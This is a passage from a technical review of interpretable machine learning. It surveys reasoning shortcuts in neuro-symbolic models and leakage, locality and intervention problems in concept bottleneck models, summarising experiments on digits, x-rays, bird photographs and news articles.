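| Synthetic traffic (rsbench) | DeepProbLog | 80% | 49% |

Guessing among ten digits would score about 10%, so a score near zero means that the networks consistently read the digits as other digits.

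In the driving task, the rules require the car to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, so a network that confuses the two still stops every time. The score of 39.4% probably exaggerates the effect of such shortcuts, because a network trained directly on annotations of the 21 conditions reached only 60.3%. Much of the shortfall must come from hard images and poor annotations. The gap of about 21 points between the two scores is a better estimate of how much end-task training lowers the score.

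This matters when people reuse the symbols or rely on their names. As Marconato and colleagues point out in their overview, it doesn't matter to someone who only wants correct answers under the same rules. If engineers put the same network into an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. A formal proof that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" unit is active would not show that it stops for pedestrians if the unit responds to red lights.

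Bortolotti and colleagues tried the ambulance rule on the synthetic traffic scenes. The F1 score of the answers fell from 80% to 62% for DeepProbLog and from 82% to 72% for Logic Tensor Networks. A classifier built on CLIP, a pretrained image model, had the lowest symbol score of the five systems, 43%, but its answers worsened the least, from 90% to 81%. Its symbols came from a separate analysis of its activations, which can add noise, so it is hard to say how much of the other systems' drop was due to misread symbols.

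### What the remedies assume

The easiest remedy is to have the network process each object separately. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on addition with all digit pairs until they had 30 models with nearly perfect training scores. When the network processed both images at once, 96.7% of the models learned a shortcut. For example, a model could swap the two digits, which leaves the sum unchanged. None learned a shortcut when the network processed the images separately. Separate processing also eliminated shortcuts in three-bit XOR, where flipping every bit changes the answer, but it would not rule out that flip in two-bit XOR, where the answer stays the same.

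This remedy assumes that engineers can divide the input into separate objects. Two digits side by side are easy to separate, but a street scene needs boxes around the objects, and a detector that draws them makes mistakes too. Reading digits separately also doesn't make up for missing training pairs. All the MNIST-EvenOdd models in the table already read them that way.

Annotating the symbols can solve the problem, because with enough annotations only the correct reading fits. The number needed depends on the network. A network that sees the whole input at once may need annotations for every combination of symbols, because it can learn the annotated combinations and misread the rest. A network that reads each object separately needs examples of each symbol.

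A few annotations may achieve little by themselves. On MNIST-EvenOdd, annotations alone left the symbol score at 0.1% for DeepProbLog and 0.2% for Logic Tensor Networks. A penalty that encourages the network to use all the digits gave scores of 0.1% and 53.9% by itself, and 88.0% and 98.6% when combined with the annotations. In the driving task, annotations raised DeepProbLog's symbol score from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered its score on the answers by about three points.

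Some methods can reduce the number of annotations needed. In one example from Takemura and colleagues, a model reads four digits in two pairs, and each pair must add up to 3. Eight readings fit even if every digit must have a different value, but annotating one digit in each pair leaves only the correct reading. In the worst case, people have to annotate every ambiguous symbol. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) instead has the network classify each symbol by its similarity to a few labelled examples. This gives a guarantee as strong as full annotation does, but only if the concepts form separate clusters in the network's internal representation, which is doubtful for the conditions in a street scene.

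Training a model on several tasks that share the same symbols can also rule out shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained models on the sums and products of three digit pairs. DeepProbLog's symbol score was 0.0% with sums alone, 37.6% with products alone and 99.8% with both. This approach requires correct answers for every task, and the tasks must be ambiguous in different ways.

It is easy to overlook a misreading when choosing such tasks. With the training pairs 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets the sum 9 and the product 20, although the overview by Marconato and colleagues states that adding products leaves only the correct reading. A third task, saying whether the first digit is larger, would rule out the swap. The products would still be needed, because reading 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 4 and 1 gives the correct sums and comparisons.

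If shortcuts remain, a model's probabilities can at least show which symbols are in doubt. For the bits 1, 0 under XOR, the model should give probability ½ to 1, 0 and ½ to the flipped reading 0, 1. Many systems can't represent this, because they give each bit an independent probability. With ½ for each bit, the pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1 get a quarter each, and both lead to the wrong answer. The bears method therefore trains several networks in a way that encourages different readings, then averages their outputs. In the driving task, the networks should give the same reading for green lights and different readings for pedestrians and red lights.

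This shows people which symbols to annotate first, but it doesn't correct any misreadings by itself. It assumes that the networks learn different shortcuts, because if they all learn the same wrong reading, the average will look confident.

### When the model learns the rules too

The models so far used fixed, correct rules. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn the rules as well. The names of the symbols are then arbitrary, so a solution that renames them can still be correct. For example, a network that flips every bit counts as correct if the learned rule undoes the flip. Any other solution that fits the training data perfectly is a "joint reasoning shortcut". There are far more shortcuts when the rules are learned. For the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits from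 0 to 4 is odd, the paper counts 64 with a fixed rule and about 100,000 with a learned one.

The paper's main theorem gives a condition under which training on answers is enough. If no joint shortcut with definite symbols exists, every model that fits the data perfectly has the correct symbols and rules, up to renaming. The theorem assumes, as before, that the image determines the symbols and the symbols determine the answer. It also assumes that when two sets of symbols lead to different answers, spreading probability over both never makes the learned rule assign a higher probability to an answer than the better set would alone.

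The experiments fit the theorem. Ordinary addition with all digit pairs has no joint shortcuts, and a concept bottleneck model trained on it without concept annotations scored 98% on answers, 99% on symbols and 100% on the rule. When the task was only to say whether the sum was odd, the same kind of model scored 90% on answers, 9% on symbols and 54% on the rule. DeepProbLog was given the correct rule for this task and still scored only 43% on symbols, because the task has shortcuts even when the rule is fixed.

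Bortolotti and colleagues then trained models without any pair that had an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model can fit the remaining pairs by reading even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtracting the second value from the first. On the missing pairs, this gives −1 instead of 1. The researchers tested whether supervising the symbols, the rule or both would prevent such failures.

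| Supervision | F1 of answers, familiar pairs | F1 of answers, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99% | 1% |
| Answers and rule | 99% | 1% |
| Answers and symbols | 97% | 40% |
| Answers, symbols and rule | 97% | 97% |

Annotating every symbol was therefore not enough when the model could still learn the wrong rule. Even with both kinds of supervision, the learned rule scored only 69% on the missing pairs when given the true digits, and the score varied widely between runs.

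## Concept bottleneck models: concept scores that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck model is trained on concept annotations as well as final answers. Koh and colleagues write it as f(g(x)). The network g gives a picture x one score for each named concept, and the network f predicts the final answer from those scores alone. People therefore tend to read the scores as the model's reasons. If the score for "bone spurs" is high and the predicted arthritis is severe, they may conclude that the bone spurs contributed to the prediction.

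That conclusion is safe only if there is no leakage, so that the score tells f about bone spurs and nothing else.

Koh and colleagues built such models to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts. They also built models to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. They compared three ways of training. In the table, c is the true concepts, y is the correct answer, L_C is the error on the concepts and L_Y is the error on the answer.

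| Training | What it minimises | Error on x-ray grade | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) for g; L_Y(f(c), y) for f | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) for g; then L_Y(f(g(x)), y) for f, with g fixed | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c) for both | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concepts | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) for both | 0.441 | 17.5% |

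In independent training, f learns from the true concepts and receives g's predictions only at test time. In sequential training, f learns from g's actual outputs, so it can adapt to them. Joint training also lets errors in the final answer change g, and therefore the information in the concept scores.

The concept units did well on the match test. Their average error on a bird attribute was about 3% under all three methods, compared with 9% for probes reading the same attributes from a standard network. The bottleneck also helped when the researchers pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The error rate on species was 63% for the standard network and 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models.

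### Correcting a concept at test time

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing the model's predicted concept values with the annotated ones. For the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

Correcting a bird attribute is less straightforward. In the sequential and joint models, f receives a raw score that can be any number, and no particular number means "red wing". Koh and colleagues therefore set the score to the 95th percentile of the unit's training scores if the attribute was present and to the 5th percentile if it was absent. They also corrected related attributes together, so that one answer about wing colour set all the wing-colour units. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. They acknowledge that these results are optimistic, because they assumed that experts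 never make mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

The training method affected how much corrections helped. Independent models did best when every concept was corrected to its true value, because f was trained on true values. Without corrections, the independent x-ray model did slightly worse than the others. In a joint x-ray model with λ reduced from 1 to 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

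Accurate concept scores did not guarantee useful corrections. When the researchers replaced the three-layer f in the x-ray model with a single linear layer, corrections helped less, even though the two versions had been about equally accurate on the concepts and the grade before correction. The researchers could not explain the difference.

### One concept does the work of ten

If each score carries information only about its own concept, a model with just one of the ten x-ray concepts should predict the grade much less accurately than a model with all ten. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by training one model on each concept alone. They compared these models with a predictor that received the concept's true value.

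| Predictor | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Given the true values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent model | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential model | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint model | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with all ten, and much better than the predictor given the concept's true value. Its single unit must have carried information about the severity of the arthritis that the concept doesn't contain. The researchers used the same λ as Koh and colleagues, so they had not deliberately given the concept annotations little weight in training.

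The sequential model's error was up to 0.09 lower than that of the predictor with true values for nine of the ten concepts, and equal for the other. Margeloiu and colleagues describe the two as similar, but the difference suggests that some extra information gets through even when g never trains on the final answer.

### How scores for "4" and "5" predict odd and even

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept scores can carry extra information. They took handwritten digits, half of them odd and half even, and removed every 4 and every 5. They then trained g on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer to both was "no" for every picture, so the true concepts could not help tell odd digits from even ones. With g fixed, they trained f to predict odd or even from the two scores, and it was right 69%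 of the time, where chance is 50%.

To see how this is possible, consider how a typical concept unit computes its score. It multiplies the activations h of the previous layer by trained weights w and adds a constant b:

s = w·h + b, probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The unit predicts "yes" when s is above zero. The points where s equals zero form the decision boundary, and an input's distance from it is |s| divided by the length of w. The score therefore records how far the input is from the boundary, as well as which side it is on. Scores of −4 and −2 give probabilities of 0.02 and 0.12. Both mean "not a 4", but f receives different numbers and can use the difference.

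In the digit experiment, the scores for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with each picture's position along the direction in which the pictures varied most. That position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy, so a score that roughly preserves it is useful even though the score's label has nothing to do with the task.

For this reason, predicted concepts can be more useful than true ones. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, g predicted the correct one of three concepts 87.0% of the time. The true concepts predicted the final answer with 74.5% accuracy, while g's scores predicted it with 95.9%. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that the concepts largely determine the answer.

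Joint training makes the effect stronger. In a toy task, each example had three independent numbers, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were positive. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a jointly trained model units for "first number positive" and "second number positive", but no unit for the third. If the first two numbers have the same sign, they determine the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third number, and the two concepts alone can't predict it better than chance.

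They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a random "yes" example gets a higher score than a random "no" example, with ties counting as half. A model given only the true values of the two concepts can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. A quarter of the pairs consist of two coin-toss examples, which tie and so contribute half of ¼, or ⅛, and the other ¾ can all be ranked correctly. A network trained on the true values reached that maximum, but the concept bottleneck model reached 0.999.

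Its two units still matched their own labels well, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98. But each also predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

### Why the obvious remedies fall short

Separate training removes the pressure to put information about the answer into the concept scores, but the scores in the digit experiment leaked such information even with separate training. Independent training also prevents f from learning to exploit differences between scores, because f is trained only on true concepts. The scores still contain the extra information, though, and a new f trained on them later can use it.

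Another idea is to add an unlabelled unit for the information that the named concepts leave out. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this in the toy model, hoping that a third unit would learn the sign of the third number. It did so inconsistently. Its AUC averaged 0.4 and varied widely between runs, and the two named units still predicted that sign with AUCs of about 0.68. Leakage remained even when all three concepts had labelled units. Each unit predicted the other two signs with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67, although the three numbers were independent.

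Concept whitening forces the units to be uncorrelated but doesn't make them independent. For example, if x is symmetrically distributed around zero, x and x² are uncorrelated, yet x determines x². The method's purity checks also reduce each concept's many activations to a single number, while f receives all of them. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a concept whitening model on the digits 1 to 6 and could still predict each of "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3" from any of its concept dimensions.

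Rounding every score to "yes" or "no" removes information about how far a picture is from the boundary, but enough yes-or-no values can together describe the picture in detail. Mahinpei and colleagues divided pictures of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 using random boundaries that correspond to no human concept. They then predicted whether each digit was odd or even from which side of each boundary its picture was on.

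| Number of meaningless concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from real-valued scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

The hard values here don't leak, because they are the true values of the concepts. But they show, like the random units that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested, that good final accuracy is poor evidence that the concepts are relevant. Hard predictions can leak, because the pattern of a unit's mistakes may depend on something other than its concept.

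### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the standard objective. The concept loss for a unit is low when a classifier can recover the concept from the unit's output, even if that output also carries other information. A representation could therefore encode the entire picture and still have the lowest possible concept loss.

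In the paper's terms, training makes the representation z_j of concept j *sufficient*, meaning that it contains everything about the concept, but doesn't make it *minimal*, which would mean that it contains nothing else. If z_j depends on other things in the picture, knowing the true concept doesn't determine what z_j should be, which also explains why Koh and colleagues had to choose percentiles when correcting a bird attribute.

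The proposed remedy, a minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a third term to the loss that trains the model to make z_j predictable from the concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if absent. The penalty grows with the squared distance between z_j and the target, and a weight γ sets its strength. Training also adds random noise to z_j, which hides small differences. The "red wing" unit should then give all pictures of red wings the same score, apart from the noise, so f can't use that score to tell them apart.

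The test for leakage left some known properties out of the concept list and measured what share of the uncertainty about them the model's representations removed, beyond what the true concepts already explained. Shapes3D and MPI3D contain images of simple objects, and the task is to name an object's shape from concepts such as its colour.

| Dataset | Leakage: standard | Leakage: minimal, low γ | Leakage: minimal, high γ | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: minimal, low γ | Accuracy: minimal, high γ |
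|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Bird photographs | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |

With a high γ, the leakage disappeared on both sets of simple images, but accuracy fell sharply. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this shouldn't count against the method, since the standard model reached its higher accuracy only by using information outside its concepts. That seems right. Two other designs that force f to use yes-or-no concept values scored only 29.7% on Shapes3D.

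The same comparison suggests that the low-γ model leaked more than its 2.5% leakage figure indicates. It still named every shape correctly, which the concepts alone don't allow, so information about shape must have been passing through units with other names. The leakage figure for Shapes3D doesn't capture this because it covers only the colours of the floor and walls. On photographs, where people would want to use such a model, even a high γ removed only a small part of the leakage on CIFAR-10 and about a third on the birds.

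### Measuring leakage without knowing what leaked

Outside an experiment, nobody has a list of all the properties that might leak. A common measure, introduced in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, therefore asks only how much more a predicted concept reveals about the final answer than the true concept does. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it for concept i as

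leakage = (I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)) / H(y)

and count negative values as zero. Here ĉ_i is the predicted concept, c_i the true one and y the answer. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, and I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another.

In the toy task with three numbers, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so H(y) is 1 bit. Learning that the first number is positive raises the probability of "yes" to ¾, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The true concept therefore provides 0.19 bits of information about the answer. A unit whose score revealed the answer completely would provide 1 bit, and its leakage would be 0.81. A similar formula compares pairs of concepts to detect units whose scores reveal more about each other than the true concepts do.

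A low leakage value doesn't guarantee that the units explain the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for an energy-based one. The energy-based model's leakage is so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Almudévar and colleagues examined this type of model's internal representation on Shapes3D and found 47.1% leakage, compared with 18.1% for the standard model. The formula also treats each unit separately, so it can miss information that only a combination of units reveals.

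Real-valued scores add a further difficulty because researchers can only estimate their mutual information. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a related measure, mostly on synthetic data, and found that its stability depended on the type of classifier used to estimate it.

Other tests measure leakage without mutual information. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. By this definition, the model that predicted odd and even from "4" and "5" leaks 19 percentage points. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares task predictions made from predicted concepts with those made from true concepts, starting with the concepts least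 related to the task. It gives the example of a model that identifies a person as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in its "young" unit.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers shuffle the concept annotations among the training pictures and retrain the model. The result is easy to interpret because the shuffled annotations contain no information about the picture or the answer, so accuracy above chance must come from somewhere else. On the paper's two leakage tests, a model that gets its concepts without human annotation leaked strongly, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

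### Is some leakage harmless?

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (June 2026) challenges the view that leakage is always a fault. He starts from the fact that real lists of concepts are incomplete. A model without the concept "scales", for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles. If f can use only the listed concepts, the model will be inaccurate, and few people will want it.

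In a test on the bird photographs using only 22 of the 112 attributes, an independent model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid model, which had 500 unlabelled units alongside the 22 named ones, identified 73.3%. The two models predicted the named attributes almost equally well.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation has a part that changes when a person corrects the concept and a remainder that doesn't. *Sufficiency* requires the remainder to keep all the information about the answer that is in the picture but not in the concepts. *Localisation* requires the correctable part to contribute what the true concept would. A model that meets both conditions could be accurate and still respond properly to corrections.

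To encourage this, he adds a loss term that replaces every concept with its true value during training and penalises errors in the final answer. He proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency under certain assumptions. He has no proof for localisation, but expects networks to learn it because using the true values directly is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

The experiments support his claim about corrections. Several leaky models that had not responded to corrections on the 22-attribute task began to respond after training with the extra term. Even an ordinary network, with no loss on its concepts, came to respond to corrections of 22 chosen neurons, and those neurons came to predict the matching attributes with an average AUC of 0.81.

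He also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The hybrid model and an independent model shared 4.31 of the five on average, nearly as many as two independent models trained from different random starts (4.45). Without the extra loss term, the overlap was only 2.01. This is good evidence that the hybrid model uses its named concepts sensibly. But those concepts can't fully explain the model's answers, since the 500 unlabelled units account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy.

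Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the named concepts only partly explain a leaky model's answers, but replies that no model can explain its answers fully from an incomplete list. This reply seems weak, because a model without leakage may often be wrong, but its answers follow entirely from its concept scores, so a person can see what they depend on. A stronger argument for his view is that the named units may still compute the concepts on their labels if the extra information stays in unnamed units. However, the joint x-ray model with one concept had no unnamed units, and the extra information went into the named one.

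### Correcting some concepts but not others

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, limits his earlier claim. It proves that localisation can hold exactly, and sufficiency can hold as closely as one likes, while correcting a concept still makes the answer worse by an arbitrarily large amount. The two conditions concern what information the representations contain, so they don't determine what f does when a person changes one part and leaves the rest alone.

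Correcting a concept score can make a correct prediction wrong, as in this example, which is not taken from the paper. Suppose a model calculates the arthritis grade by adding the output of its "bone spur" unit, 0 or 1, to the output of an unlabelled unit. For a grade 2 knee with a bone spur, the "bone spur" unit wrongly outputs 0 and the unlabelled unit outputs 2, so the predicted grade is correct. If a radiologist notices the mistake and changes the 0 to 1, the model predicts grade 3.

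Training with every concept corrected discourages this, but a radiologist or birdwatcher will usually correct only a few concepts. Verghese and colleagues tested partial corrections on the bird photographs. They chose 80 sets of 50 attributes, trained hybrid models on each, and corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders. They called an order harmful if the average loss on the final answer ever rose above its level before the first correction.

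With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, correcting all 50 attributes reduced the loss on average, but 91.2% of the correction orders were harmful at some point. The researchers then added a second term that penalises any increase in loss when one more concept is corrected. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before any corrections stayed at about 78%.

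These increases are small, and a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers, so the 91.2% figure may overstate the problem. Still, an expert who makes a few correct changes can't assume that each one improves the prediction. The original loss term also made the concept scores slightly less accurate, raising their mean squared error from 0.141 to 0.156. The second term lowered it to 0.146.

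Harm was more common when the attributes left out of the list mattered more to the answer. Leakage also improves accuracy most in this situation, so the two papers describe a trade-off more than they disagree. According to both, a model with an incomplete list needs extra information to be accurate.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the conflict by updating the unlabelled units when a person corrects a concept. Their model learns how named and unlabelled units vary together. If an unlabelled unit tends to be high when "red wing" is high, correcting "red wing" downwards also lowers the unlabelled unit. They report better accuracy than competing models when the list of named concepts is incomplete, with corrections still effective. Because the method depends on learned correlations, a correction doesn't change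 an unlabelled unit that is independent of the named ones, and an unlabelled unit that depends on them too strongly adds little new information.

### Text, and text with images

Leakage also occurs when the input includes text. Moreau and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models to sort news articles with photographs into sport, music, food and technology. Early in training, a unit labelled "athletic performance" was most active for sport, as it should be. But its typical values also differed clearly between food, music and technology, which athletic performance doesn't distinguish. The final layer could use these differences to recognise the subject.

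The researchers added the leakage formula to the training loss. In their tests on the news articles, this reduced average leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%. Replacing the usual linear final layer with a more flexible one reduced leakage from 0.208 to 0.145 by itself. A linear layer can't express every relationship between concepts and answers, so joint training may compensate by putting extra information into the scores.

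On AG News, a text-only collection of news articles, two earlier jointly trained designs had leakage of 0.21 and 0.24 and an accuracy of 91.0%. An independent model had leakage of 0.028 and an accuracy of 86.6%, while the new model had leakage of 0.005 and an accuracy of 90.6%. But on bird pictures with descriptions, using a larger underlying network, the new model had more leakage than the independent model (0.045 compared with 0.025).

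Correcting concepts gave similar results on the articles with photographs. Only the new model Moreau and colleagues proposed kept improving as they corrected more concepts, and one of the earlier designs got worse. But their "true" concept values came from models rather than people. Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed the concepts, and other models scored how similar each text and image was to them. Low leakage therefore means that a unit contains little information beyond this similarity score, which may be a poor measure of a concept such as "athletic performance".

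Researchers have also built concept units into models that generate text. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has "known" concepts, learned from supervision, and "unknown" ones, discovered during training. Each concept has its own vector, which the model already uses, so nobody has to estimate it afterwards. The researchers can push the text towards or away from a concept by adding a multiple of its vector to the model's activations. An effect on the text shows that the vector matters, but finding out whether it carries only the named concept requires checking whether anything besides that concept changes in the text.

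Setting a concept to a chosen value is also harder here than in an x-ray model. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) describes a model in which one part turns a text into a code with a section for each attribute, and another part uses a chosen code to control the writing. The paper finds that the obvious way to choose a code, working backwards from the classifier that reads the attribute, fails without any visible sign. This problem is probably related to why Koh and colleagues had to pick percentiles. A classifier can give many different codes the same label, but the part of the model that writes the text may produce different text from them.

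## Concept bottleneck models: "wing" detectors that respond to the whole bird

Leakage concerns the information a concept score passes to the rest of the model. Which part of the picture the score depends on is a separate question. Training on concept annotations checks only a unit's output, so a unit labelled "wing pattern" can produce the right output without responding to the wing, by using anything else in the picture that correlates with the wing pattern.

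CUB, the collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, makes this especially easy. Each of its 11,788 photographs went to one online worker, who recorded which of 312 attributes it showed. To reduce errors, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each of the 200 species, kept 112 attributes and gave every photograph of a species the same annotations. If most photographs of a species show a striped wing, all of them count as showing one, even those where the wing is out of the frame.

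A network can therefore learn to recognise the species and output that species' list of attributes. It would get a perfect concept score without examining the wings, as Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They found that the shared annotations agree with the workers' original ones on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs, yet concept bottleneck models typically match the shared annotations on about 95%. A unit that detected what was visible in each photograph should match them less often. The workers also made mistakes, so 82% isn't an exact ceiling for such a unit, but counting only the annotations they were sure of raised the agreement to just 84%.

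It is debatable whether inferring a bird's features from its species is a fault. A birdwatcher who recognises a species can also tell you the colour of a hidden tail, and "grey tail" could mean that the bird has a grey tail or that a grey tail is visible. But the inference fails on either reading when a bird is unusual for its species. It also makes corrections unreliable. If the "curved beak" score tracks the species, the final classifier learns to treat it as evidence about the species, so an expert who changes the score after looking at the beak is changing the classifier's evidence about the species.

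### Saliency maps of wings and legs

A saliency map scores each pixel by its influence on a chosen output. The simplest kind measures how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly.

Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for concept units trained on the bird photographs. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the entire bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg under all three methods tried. Independent training didn't help, probably because it still uses the same shared annotations, even though it removes the influence of the final answer.

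This evidence consists of a few example pictures, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may be ill-suited to concept bottleneck models. Later measurements support their doubt. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of positive saliency that fell inside the region annotated for each concept. For a standard concept bottleneck model on the bird photographs, the share was 22%, 28% or 65%, depending on the saliency method. Under any one method, the six models compared differed by much less than that. On Pascal-Part, a dataset with smaller annotated parts, no model reached 10% under any method, though saliency is also less likely to fall inside a small region.

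### Playing cards and chest x-rays

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, blame the bird dataset rather than the models. They generated pictures of three playing cards, using the individual cards as concepts and the type of poker hand as the final answer. Every annotated card was fully visible. When they drew the cards at random from a full pack, most units had 70% to 80% of their positive saliency on the correct card. A network trained without concept annotations had 30% to 40%, about what an even spread over three cards would give.

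The researchers then imitated the bird annotations by making each type of hand always consist of the same three cards. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, but most units no longer picked out their own card. The two and four of hearts, for example, appeared only together, so the network could not learn from training which pixels belonged to which card. The four of clubs and the four of spades each appeared in two types of hand, and their units did pick out the right card. Appearing in several types of hand was not always enough, since the unit for the five of diamonds, which appeared in three, still relied partly on the five of clubs.

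Their second dataset, CheXpert, has 224,316 chest x-rays with 13 findings such as "fracture", annotated separately for each x-ray. The saliency maps differed between findings and often overlapped the regions that radiologists had outlined. But for every finding, on average less than 40% of the saliency fell inside the outline. When the researchers retrained the model on x-rays with a few fixed combinations of findings, the units all used similar regions. So the x-rays support the reply only partly, whereas the cards support it well. Many of the x-ray annotations were also inaccurate, because software had extracted them from written reports and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present.

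### Hiding the part

Researchers can avoid saliency maps by hiding part of the picture and recording whether the concept score changes. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), blacking out either the part a concept refers to or an unrelated part. Scores run from 0 to 1. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score, and a label-free model gets its concept annotations from another AI model.

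| Pictures | Model | Change when the relevant part is hidden | Change when an unrelated part is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Standard | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes | Standard | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Synthetic shapes | Standard | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic shapes | Concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |

On the birds, it hardly mattered which part was hidden. With the tail blacked out, the model could still report the tail's colour.

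Each position in the synthetic pictures held a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so one shape gave no information about another. On these pictures, the standard model's units depended on the right position, which supports Furby and colleagues without relying on saliency maps. But the concept embedding model, trained on the same shapes, hardly distinguished the two cases, so uncorrelated concepts don't guarantee the right dependence in every design. Even in standard models, the most damaging change the researchers found outside a concept's region shifted the score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks.

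When concepts are correlated, a unit can be accurate without responding to the part it is named for. If white-breasted birds nearly always have white tails and other birds rarely do, a "white tail" unit can respond only to the breast, much as the "red" detector described earlier responded only to circles. A theorem by Raman and colleagues extends this to cases where several concepts together predict another. In their experiments, training on more combinations of concepts made each unit's output change less when the other concepts changed.

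Blacking out part of a photograph produces a picture unlike anything in training, so Saralajew and colleagues used blurring instead. In a concept embedding model, blurring the relevant part lowered the concept score by 0.034 on average, compared with 0.031 for an unrelated part. The same blurring changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so the model was using the blurred part to identify the bird even though the concept score a person would inspect barely changed.

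They also built a network that calculates each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so the patch behind each score is known exactly. The table shows how often that patch lay near the part of the bird the concept names.

| Annotations used in training | Head concepts | Body concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by the species | 80% | 18% |
| Separate for each photograph | 59% | 46% |

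With shared annotations, units for the body, wing and tail mostly used the head, which is very useful for identifying a species. Separate annotations reduced this reliance on the head, but the patch was still near the right place for only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts. Restricting a unit to a small patch therefore doesn't ensure that it uses the right one.

### Swapping one attribute

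Hiding a wing removes evidence for the label but adds none against it, so a better test would show the network a familiar bird with the wrong wing. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to produce 38,400 pictures of birds from 33 species, with one attribute replaced in each, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. The table shows how often each model and a group of volunteers reported the new attribute, and how often they reported the original one.

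| Judge | Reported the new attribute | Reported the removed attribute | Concept accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent model | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
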